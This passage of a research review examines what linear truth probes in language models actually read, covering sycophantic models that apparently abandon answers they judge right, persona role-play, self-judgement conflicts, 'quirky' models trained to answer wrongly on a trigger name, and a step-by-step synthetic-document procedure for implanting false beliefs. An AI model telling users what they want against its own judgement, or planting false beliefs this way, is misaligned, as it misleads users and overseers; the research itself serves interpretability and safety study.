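The probe could still be reading belief if the rise reflected growing confidence in the wrong answer, but the model's self-judgement showed little sign of this. Tran measured self-judgement as the probability the model gave to its answer being true, which changed by only 0.012 on the same answers. After users pushed a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while the self-judgement's stayed at about 0.86.

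The self-judgements also suggest that a model can give in to a user without changing its belief. When Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a right answer under pressure, the probability it gave to its answer being true fell by 0.845 on average, which means it judged its new answer to be false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that models don't agree blindly. They detect the error with the same components they use for other false statements, it argues, and later components produce agreement anyway. In Llama's 70B model, an update that cut such agreement tenfold left those components in place.

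In the sycophancy data of Ying and colleagues, it was unclear whether a model that switched to the user's answer was lying or had been persuaded. Tran's result makes lying more plausible, although it comes from a different model and from trivia questions.

### Playing a historical figure

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested directly whether a model takes on the beliefs of a persona it plays. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 statements that the person would have believed ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. All 240 are false today, so a difference between the two groups can't be due to their truth.

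They induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the person, the period and the limits of the person's knowledge
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the first person, without the person's name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model towards a written description of the character and then on self-descriptions

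For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, which misbehave much more widely after training on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice. They trained the probes on the Marks and Tegmark statements. They also had each model assert a false statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it stood by the claim.

| Method | Probe's advantage for falsehoods the persona believed | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended |
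|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.86 | – | – |
| 32 biographical facts | 0.46 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.93 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.56 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | 0.28 | 56% |

The advantage is how much better the believed falsehoods fared than the rejected ones once the model adopted the persona. The shift uses a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The first column appears to use the probe's raw scores, so the two columns aren't comparable. The last row covers other falsehoods, and its shift is only for those about historical atrocities.

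The personas shifted the probe's scores toward their beliefs, but the shift was small compared with the gap between believed falsehoods and accepted truths. After fine-tuning on answers, the falsehoods the personas believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before, while statements that were true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. The fine-tuned model also defended those accepted truths 65% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true, and that deeper training can change both.

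They acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and old scientific errors do tend to sound more plausible than invented ones. Another problem is that the probes were trained on plain text but applied to chat-formatted text. On Llama, they transferred well at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92) but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

To check that the advantage comes from the persona, the researchers replaced the 32 facts with facts about other historical people. On Llama, the advantage fell from 0.88 to 0.67, so about three quarters of it didn't depend on the facts being about the right person. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the advantage disappeared. But the Llama figures are hard to interpret because they match those for layer 30, where the probe had failed the transfer check.

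### True and false answers under the same persona

Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the statements and placed them in the user's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used answers that the models wrote in character. Their 15 personas include a flat-earther and an astrologer, fictional figures such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and historical ones such as a phlogiston chemist. Three models each answered 1,486 questions on which the persona contradicts the facts, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers.

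In the first test, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so all the true answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a persona prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the prompt alone. The second test removes this cue by placing both answers after the persona prompt. The flat-earther now says that the Earth is flat in one copy and round in the other. A probe that reads default belief should still score 1, while one that reads persona belief should score 0.

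Three further tests set truth against one other property at a time:

- **Likelihood.** In a long game, the model earns points for false answers and gives them in almost every round. By the final question, a false answer is far more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
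- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets, and the false one follows the instruction.

They evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
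|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after an honest or untruthful instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
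| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The biggest drop is from 0.901 to 0.328, for the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?". Inserting an answer the model didn't write can't explain this drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead.

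Von Klinski and colleagues train the new probe on true and false statements in chat format, both affirmative and negated, and on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest, so the honest label goes to the reply that is disobedient and less likely. The probe's score of 1.000 on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, as they say, but none of the training examples involves a persona.

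Some of the improvement comes from changing where the probe is read rather than from the new examples. The plain-text probe's shared-prompt score rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when it was read at the marker that ends a reply instead of at the last word of the statement. The instructions to answer wrongly accounted for most of the remaining improvement. The new probe also scored well on the other two models, with 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. It did worst on fictional personas, scoring only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3.

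Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance and likelihood explain many of the failures under the shared prompt. The table supports this only partly. The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, has the best shared-prompt score of the earlier probes, 0.901. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe got at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders remain. Alternatively, this probe may partly follow the persona, since by a flat-earther's standards, saying the Earth is round would be a lie.

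Each of the special tests also uses only one template, so a single quirk can decide the result for every example. The probe trained on chat replies scored 0.000 on the persona-belief test with Gemma 3 and 1.000 with Gemma 4.

A larger limit is that the new probe's score can't show whether it follows the facts or the assistant's default belief. Von Klinski and colleagues asked the default assistant each question five times and dropped the questions it got wrong, because they wanted to test knowledge that the model demonstrably has. Every remaining answer that matches the default belief is therefore also true, which is another case of aliasing. The score of 0.976 shows only that the probe mostly doesn't follow the persona.

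### Is the probe confounded, or does belief change?

The new probe is the best evidence that earlier probes were confounded. It still separated true answers from false ones in the same models under the same persona prompts, so the prompts hadn't erased the information. Schouten's random characters also suggest confounding, since they moved the scores without giving the models any reason to change their beliefs. *The Geometry of Lies* adds a case in which wording is the confounder. Al Zami and colleagues built directions from the difference between deceptive and honest personas. When a model falsely claimed not to know an answer, these directions mostly responded to the words of the denial. When honest and dishonest denials used the same words, the main directions did no better than random ones on two of the four models.

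But recovering the default view with a probe doesn't show that the model is relying on that view at that moment. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which linear probes could decode both what a character in a story believes and what is true in the story. A model that plays a flat-earther may likewise represent both the flat-earther's view and the assistant's view. The new probe's labels then favor outputs that match the facts over outputs that match the prompt.

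A model's behaviour is partial evidence of whether it relies on a claim. The personas that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned usually gave up their false claims when challenged, and reasoned consistently from them only about a third of the time, which looks more like acting than believing. After Open Character Training, the model reasoned consistently from its false claims 70% of the time and the probe's reading had also moved, so it is more plausible in that case that the model's beliefs changed.

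When only the context pushes a false view, the results of Lampinen and colleagues are the hardest to explain away. Their probe, like that of von Klinski and colleagues, was trained on instructions to answer wrongly, with factual labels, and read Gemma 3 27B. It reversed after a conversation about chakras, whereas von Klinski and colleagues' probe scored 0.900 on that model under persona prompts. The experiments also differ in context length, topic and the token the probe reads, and von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions. Running the von Klinski probe on the chakras conversation would help to explain the reversal. If it still ranked the factual answers higher, the earlier reversal was probably a fault of the Lampinen probe. If it also reversed, it would be harder to rule out a change in what the model takes to be true.

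## When the model is mistaken, does the probe follow the facts or the model?

Models also get sums and facts wrong when nothing in the context pushes them towards a mistake. A probe can then agree with the facts or with the model, but not both. The most direct way to find out what a model takes to be true is to ask it, as Lu did by having models judge their own answers.

### Right but rejected, wrong but endorsed

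Lu gave maths problems and film questions ("Who acted as [character] in the movie [movie]?") to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times with some randomness, so it often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. For each such question, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer at random and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu counted an answer as endorsed if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 70%, and as rejected if the probability was at most 30%. If the probability for either answer fell in between, Lu dropped both.

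This produces four groups of answers:

| | The model endorses it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Lu recorded the activation at the last token of the answer, before asking the model for its judgement, so a probe couldn't read the "Yes" or "No".

A probe scores group A above group D whether it reads correctness or the model's judgement. In the conflict cases, a probe that reads correctness scores the right answers that the model rejects (B) above the wrong answers that it endorses (C), while one that reads the model's judgement does the reverse. The AUROC for ranking C above B is therefore below 0.5 if the probe follows the facts and above 0.5 if it follows the model.

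Lu compares three directions, built from the average activation μ of each group:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_mix comes from examples where the model's judgement matches the facts. W_meta, the judgement direction, comes from comparing endorsed and rejected answers that are equally correct. W_truth, the correctness direction, comes from comparing right and wrong answers that received the same judgement.

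A simple model shows what each direction picks up. Let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one, and suppose that, apart from noise,

x = o c + s j + o s k

where the vectors c, j and k are the effects of correctness, of judgement and of their combination. Substituting the four group averages gives W_truth = 2c, W_meta = 2j and W_mix = 2c + 2j, since k cancels each time. The averages of C and B differ by 2j − 2c, so W_mix scores C above B by

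(2c + 2j) · (2j − 2c) = 4(|j|² − |c|²)

If c has length 1 and j has length 2, the same arithmetic as for negation shows that the wrong but endorsed answers score 12 points higher. A probe trained only on examples where two labels agree follows whichever property has the larger effect on the activations.

### What carried over between maths and films

For the main test, Lu fitted directions on one subject, applied them to the conflict cases of the other, and averaged the results over the layers between 40% and 80% of each model's depth. Four models and two subjects gave eight transfers.

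Lu first fitted an ordinary mass-mean probe to separate right from wrong answers, without using the model's self-judgements. In all eight transfers, it tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed higher than right answers the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

This is surprising because Qwen2.5-7B endorsed its right maths answers only moderately more often than its wrong ones (93% against 75%). In the simple model, the contrast between right and wrong answers therefore contains the full effect of correctness but only 18% of the effect of judgement (0.93 − 0.75 = 0.18). For a probe based on this contrast to follow judgement on film questions, the judgement effect must be much stronger than the correctness effect, the correctness effect must fail to carry over from maths to films, or the two effects must overlap.

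The results for the other two directions suggest an overlap:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Judgement direction: AUROC for self-judgement | Correctness direction: AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
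| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction transferred in every test, while the correctness direction always scored below chance. In conflict cases the model rejects every right answer, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is also 0.833 for self-judgement. The direction Lu built to isolate correctness was therefore tracking the model's judgement too. Even on held-out questions from the same subject, it worked in only one of eight cases, Llama on maths.

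One possible reason is that the yes-or-no label ignores confidence, so a "Yes" at 71% counts the same as a "Yes" at 99%. If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the right and wrong answers it endorses will still differ in confidence, and Lu's formula would attribute that difference to correctness.

Lu also applied the directions, without refitting, to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TruthfulQA, whose questions people and models often answer with common misconceptions. Here Lu supplied each option as if the model had chosen it. In all 16 combinations of model, source and target, the judgement direction scored above 0.5 for self-judgement (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 for correctness (0.206 to 0.487). Differences in the probability or length of the answers didn't explain the results for maths and films, and neither shuffled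 labels nor random directions reproduced them. The findings fit Tran's result that a probe gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model kept after a user asked again.

These results may not generalise far. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. The conflict cases come from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and that it then judges confidently. For OLMo, only 362 of 5,549 maths questions met both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cases occur in ordinary use. Lu tested only differences between averages, and a more flexible probe might find a correctness signal that these miss.

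Self-judgement is also an imperfect measure of belief. A model may endorse an answer because it has just given it, or because it sounds familiar or fluent, and Lu says the experiment can't distinguish these cases from ones where the model checked the answer. So the result shows that these probes follow something closer to the model's verdict than to the facts. This is good evidence that they don't read what is true, but weaker evidence that they read what the model believes.

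### Two results that seem to point the other way

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) mainly study how often two models accept the same false claim, but also compare probes with the model's own confidence. They asked 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether claims were true. For each model, they kept the half of the claims on which its probability of "Yes" was furthest from 0.5, and measured how well a probe and the model's own probability each separated true claims from false ones.

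On TruthfulQA, the models were wrong about 39% of these confident cases. The probe beat the model's own probability for all 15 models, with a median AUROC advantage of 0.18 for mass-mean probes and 0.30 for logistic regression. A probe that reproduced the model's ranking would have had no advantage, so these probes must have departed from that ranking in the direction of the facts. The advantage ranged from 0.03 and 0.06 for Llama-405B to 0.36 and 0.44 for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model.

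It was much smaller on film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and questions about whether one text implies another. The median was between 0.008 and 0.051 for mass-mean probes and between 0.019 and 0.116 for logistic regression. The models were right in 74% to 83% of their confident cases on these datasets, so a probe had fewer errors to correct.

The other result comes from *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, which uses a different fourfold design. The researchers took answers that a model had written, added the word "True" or "False" to each, and trained a probe to detect whether the added word was appropriate:

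| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "True" | 1 |
| Right | "False" | 0 |
| Wrong | "True" | 0 |
| Wrong | "False" | 1 |

With equal numbers in each row, nothing about the answer alone predicts the label. For example, if right answers tend to be short, short answers still have the label 1 only half the time. The added word alone doesn't predict the label either, so the probe has to combine the word with the answer.

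The researchers trained small neural networks in this way on trivia questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions, and 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.68 on two other question sets. Probes trained on plain right-or-wrong labels did better on the trivia questions for two of the three models, but worse in five of the six tests on the other question sets. That suggests the probes trained on plain labels relied partly on surface features of the trivia answers, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

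Linear probes did worse than the neural networks in all but one of the transfers, and the paper concludes that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. The labels may contribute to this, because a linear probe needs the model to have already combined the added word with a signal about the answer, as with "not" and the claim it negates. A neural network can combine them itself.

### Do the results conflict?

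The fourfold labels control for surface features but not for the model's beliefs. A probe that checks only whether the added word matches the model's belief about the answer will beat chance if the model tends to believe its right answers more than its wrong ones. That is likely here, because the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and the model probably didn't believe many of the wrong ones. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.7 over all answers while following the model on every conflict case, like the belief reader in the example of 1,000 statements.

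The TruthfulQA result can't be explained this way, because the probes did better there than the model's own verdicts. But Gorbett and colleagues trained their probes on other, labelled TruthfulQA questions. The model was confidently wrong on so many of these that a probe that tracked only the model's self-judgement would have scored badly in training, so fitting strongly favoured a probe that contradicted the model. Lu's directions, which came from maths and films, followed the model on TruthfulQA.

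Such a probe may learn patterns specific to TruthfulQA, whose false answers are often popular misconceptions. Gorbett and colleagues also trained classifiers to pick out the false claims that two models' probes had both accepted. On TruthfulQA, these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.80 when trained on that dataset, but only 0.54 when trained on the other four. This suggests that the signs of a confident error differ between TruthfulQA and ordinary questions, although it isn't a direct test of the truth probes.

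The three studies measure different things. Lu's shows what a direction follows when applied to a new subject, Gorbett and colleagues' shows what a probe can extract with labels from the same subject, and the fourfold design shows that surface features aren't the whole signal. Together they suggest that a probe can follow the model's judgement by default and still learn to contradict it when the training labels do.

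### When a probe beats the model's answers

A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers is often taken as a sign of hidden knowledge. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that contain the exact answer and reported that a model can encode the right answer internally while generating a wrong one. Their probes transferred between similar tasks but not different kinds of task, and they concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

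Before inferring hidden knowledge, it helps to know how the probe and the answer differ. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was. They compared linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with the probabilities that the models gave to the possible answers. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Dataset | Direct query | Probe | Weighted average of both |
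|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false assertions) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95%, while the probe gives it 48%. The probe is scored as correct because 48% is below 50%, but with a margin that small, it has detected that the answer is doubtful without identifying the right one.

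In other cases the probe and the query were accurate on different questions, so averaging them helped. If the model had known everything the probe could find and only failed to output it, the query should have added little.

Liu and colleagues call a case "deception" when the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong, but they don't mean to imply intent. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. GPT-J's direct answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern.

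The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because it learns from thousands of labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on BoolQ.

### A verdict lost at the last step

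In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument it hadn't seen in training.

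They then looked at the model's output before it becomes an answer. The model gives each possible next token a score, and its choice between the two words depends only on the margin:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above zero. If m were 6 for every valid conclusion and 4 for every invalid one, the model would always answer "YES" even though m separated the two kinds perfectly. Similarly, the real margins were positive on all 1,200 trials but tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887).

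The output therefore already contained most of the hidden verdict, but a badly placed threshold obscured it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number on other types of argument, and using it to move the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins around zero.

The probe's remaining advantage over the margin was 0.076, and it shrank to 0.010 and 0.008 in versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the 82 trials that the 4-billion model got wrong, the probe was still right 63% of the time. But some of the probe's success had nothing to do with logic, since a probe scored 0.817 even when the researchers removed the premises, apparently by detecting which conclusions sounded plausible.

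This kind of gap is fairly harmless for the question of belief. If a model answers "YES" to everything, its answers don't show what it believes, and its probabilities are probably a better guide. A probe that matches the margin but not the answer may therefore reflect the model's belief more accurately than the answer does.

The same problem could affect Lu's labels. For every model, half of the retained maths answers were right, yet Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its retained answers and Qwen2.5-14B only 28%. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 55% of its right answers. Some of the difference between the models probably comes from how readily each says "Yes", not from what it believes about the sums.

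Other recent comparisons with strong baselines have also found small gaps:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used information from the output. The AUROC rose by 0.002 and 0.004 on one task and by 0.029 and 0.060 on another, for a Qwen and a Llama model.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The paper points out that a model has to encode whether it will refuse, because refusing is its own decision, but it needn't encode whether its answer matches the world.

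When models write longer answers, the text can predict correctness better than the activations. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and found that, for the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text.

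By contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on activations to estimate economic statistics. With a few dozen labelled examples, these were often more accurate than the language model's written estimates, especially for less common statistics. The pattern held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. The activations clearly contain useful information that is missing from the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the model knows the statistics.

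Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also found large gains. On factual multiple-choice questions, a direction fitted on 50 examples chose the right answer up to 32 percentage points more often than the model's probabilities did. On TruthfulQA, the gain was 38 to 52 points, but most of it depended on labels from TruthfulQA itself. In three small models, a direction fitted on science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points. The baseline was the probability the model gives to each option's wording, which needn't match its judgement of whether the option is correct. The gains disappeared when a model wrote five answers of its own to each trivia question. Using the science direction to choose among them gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer.

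### Is the information about the model at all?

If a probe reads a model's belief, it should need that model's activations. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. They took the activations from the end of the question, before any answer.

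On the full test sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. A probe on Gemma's activations can't read what Llama believes, so its success must come from something the two models share, such as how hard the question is. Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Pairs of models in this study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

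Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a consistent but small advantage, which closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The advantage grew in deeper layers, as we would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. In maths there was no advantage, even in the later layers.

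These probes predict success before an answer exists, so they show that good accuracy can come almost entirely from the question. They don't show what a truth probe reads from a finished statement, but a probe that gives low scores to answers to hard questions will often be right where the model is wrong, even though it has learned very little about the facts or the model's beliefs.

Recall is a second candidate for what probes track. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in which the model draws on what it has learned about the subject from errors in which it doesn't. Errors made without that learned information form distinctive clusters in the activations and are easy to detect, but the activations for errors that draw on it largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail on them. They conclude that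 internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truthfulness.

This fits Lu's results. If a model strongly associates Australia with Sydney, it may "recall" Sydney as the capital the same way it recalls Paris for France, and then endorse it. A probe that gives both answers a high score fails to detect the error, but it does what a probe for belief should do. A probe for successful recall would do the same, so these errors can't show which of the two the probe measures. But if the model invents an answer without any such association, it may have no belief about it.

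### Being right without the model believing it

Even if a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, and neither a threshold nor the difficulty of the questions explains the gap, the model might not believe what the probe gets right, for at least two reasons.

One possibility is that the probe reverses a signal for something other than truth, such as popularity. Suppose every false claim in a dataset is a popular saying and every true one is a dull correction. A model trained on human text probably encodes how popular a claim is, so the probe can classify every claim correctly by giving popular ones low scores, even those the model accepts. Such a probe would seem to reveal knowledge that the model suppresses, but it would also give a low score to "The Earth is round", which is popular and true. TruthfulQA is less extreme than this, but close enough that a probe that does well on it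 should also be tested on ordinary facts.

The other possibility is that the probe draws a conclusion the model never draws. A model may encode that a county is rural, poor and dependent on one industry. A regression on labelled counties can learn from the labels how these features relate to unemployment, and produce a better estimate than the model's answer. *Revealing economic facts* also used activations to fill gaps in tables of data, which requires only that the activations correlate with the missing values.

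*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar case in models that process images. Probes on the activations before an answer could identify which items belonged to the correct solution more accurately than they could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The paper does not conclude that the model had solved the task internally, since a probe can use information that the model doesn't.

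Lu's question to the model could help separate these cases from hidden belief. Researchers could ask the model whether it believes the answers that a probe correctly marks as wrong. If it answers no, its later judgement agrees with the probe, and the first answer was probably a slip. If it answers with a firm yes, the probe is more likely to reflect what is true than what the model believes. This test still relies on the model's own report, which a tendency to answer "Yes" can distort, so some researchers instead train a known false belief into the model.

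## What does a probe read after false beliefs are trained into a model?

Researchers can train a model to believe a specific falsehood. Suppose a model correctly believes that cakes are usually baked at 350°F, and further training makes it believe that they are usually baked at 450°F. The statement "Cakes are usually baked at 450°F" is still false, so a probe that reads truth should still give it a low score, while a probe that reads belief should now give it a high score. The researchers know in advance which statement to test, and they can compare its score before and after training. They also don't have to rely on the model's natural mistakes, which tend to involve hard or obscure questions.

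The test works only if training changes what the model believes. A model that has only learned to say "450" still believes the old figure, so a probe that reads truth and a probe that reads belief should both give 450 a low score.

### Wrong answers on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give false answers while keeping their ability to give correct ones. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as true for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, so the correct label for "25 + 14 = 49" is false for Alice but the trained label is true for Bob.

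The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model outputs the correct answer, so a probe could learn either the output or the truth, as in Jayabahu's game. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts and, as in Garg's formula, measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered. All the scores are AUROCs for the correct answer. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. A recovery of 0 means the probe does no better than the one trained on Bob's answers, and 1 means it reads the correct answer as well as if Alice were in the prompt.

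The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is a recovery of 75% before rounding. Results varied between tasks, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. (On two tasks, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the measure means little.)

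The result also depended on the layer, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested probes on the kind of prompt they were trained on and used the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing reached 95% of its maximum. This method doesn't require knowing how the model behaves with Bob.

These results show that a probe's reading can differ from the model's output, but not that it can differ from the truth. The models still answered correctly whenever Alice was in the prompt, and there is no evidence that they believed 25 + 14 is 49. Several of the tasks ask "Does Bob think that...?", and Bob's mistaken answer is arguably the right reply. The models' beliefs therefore match the truth throughout, and the probes could be reading either.

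Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and these didn't follow the model's output in Alice's prompts either. This suggests that the models represent both answers whichever name is in the prompt, and that the labels determine which one a probe picks up. A test can separate truth from belief only if the model is mistaken with both names.

### Implanting a belief with documents

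Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to make a model mistaken in this way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a version of a procedure that Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen falsehood is true, with background, evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents, writes them, and revises each one. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
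3. Put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train a chat model to predict all this text token by token, without training it to predict the tag.

The training data includes the tag and the web pages because models trained without them kept mentioning the implanted fact in answers about other subjects. The tag lets a model learn that the fact comes up constantly in tagged documents but not elsewhere.

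Models trained on paraphrases of the original description did about as well as models trained on more varied documents when asked directly about the fact, but worse when a question required applying it to something else.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Overwhelming evidence to the contrary |
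| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Background knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports that they voted against doing so |
| Event after the cutoff | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

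Claims about events after the training cutoff are a poor test of whether a probe reads facts, because the model had not learned what happened. The subtle claims and the claims about earlier events are better tests, because the model had learned something that contradicts them.

### How firmly the models held the false claims

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with two other ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written for each claim. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights behind individual associations, such as the link between cakes and a temperature.

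The researchers tested whether the models both repeated the claims and applied them. For the baking claim, a model might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also challenged the models by telling them they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking them to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the claim, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

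Prompted models applied the claims well but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. Models trained on documents applied the claims and usually defended them, except for some of the egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the experiment was run with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, at most 10% of answers switched sides partway through.

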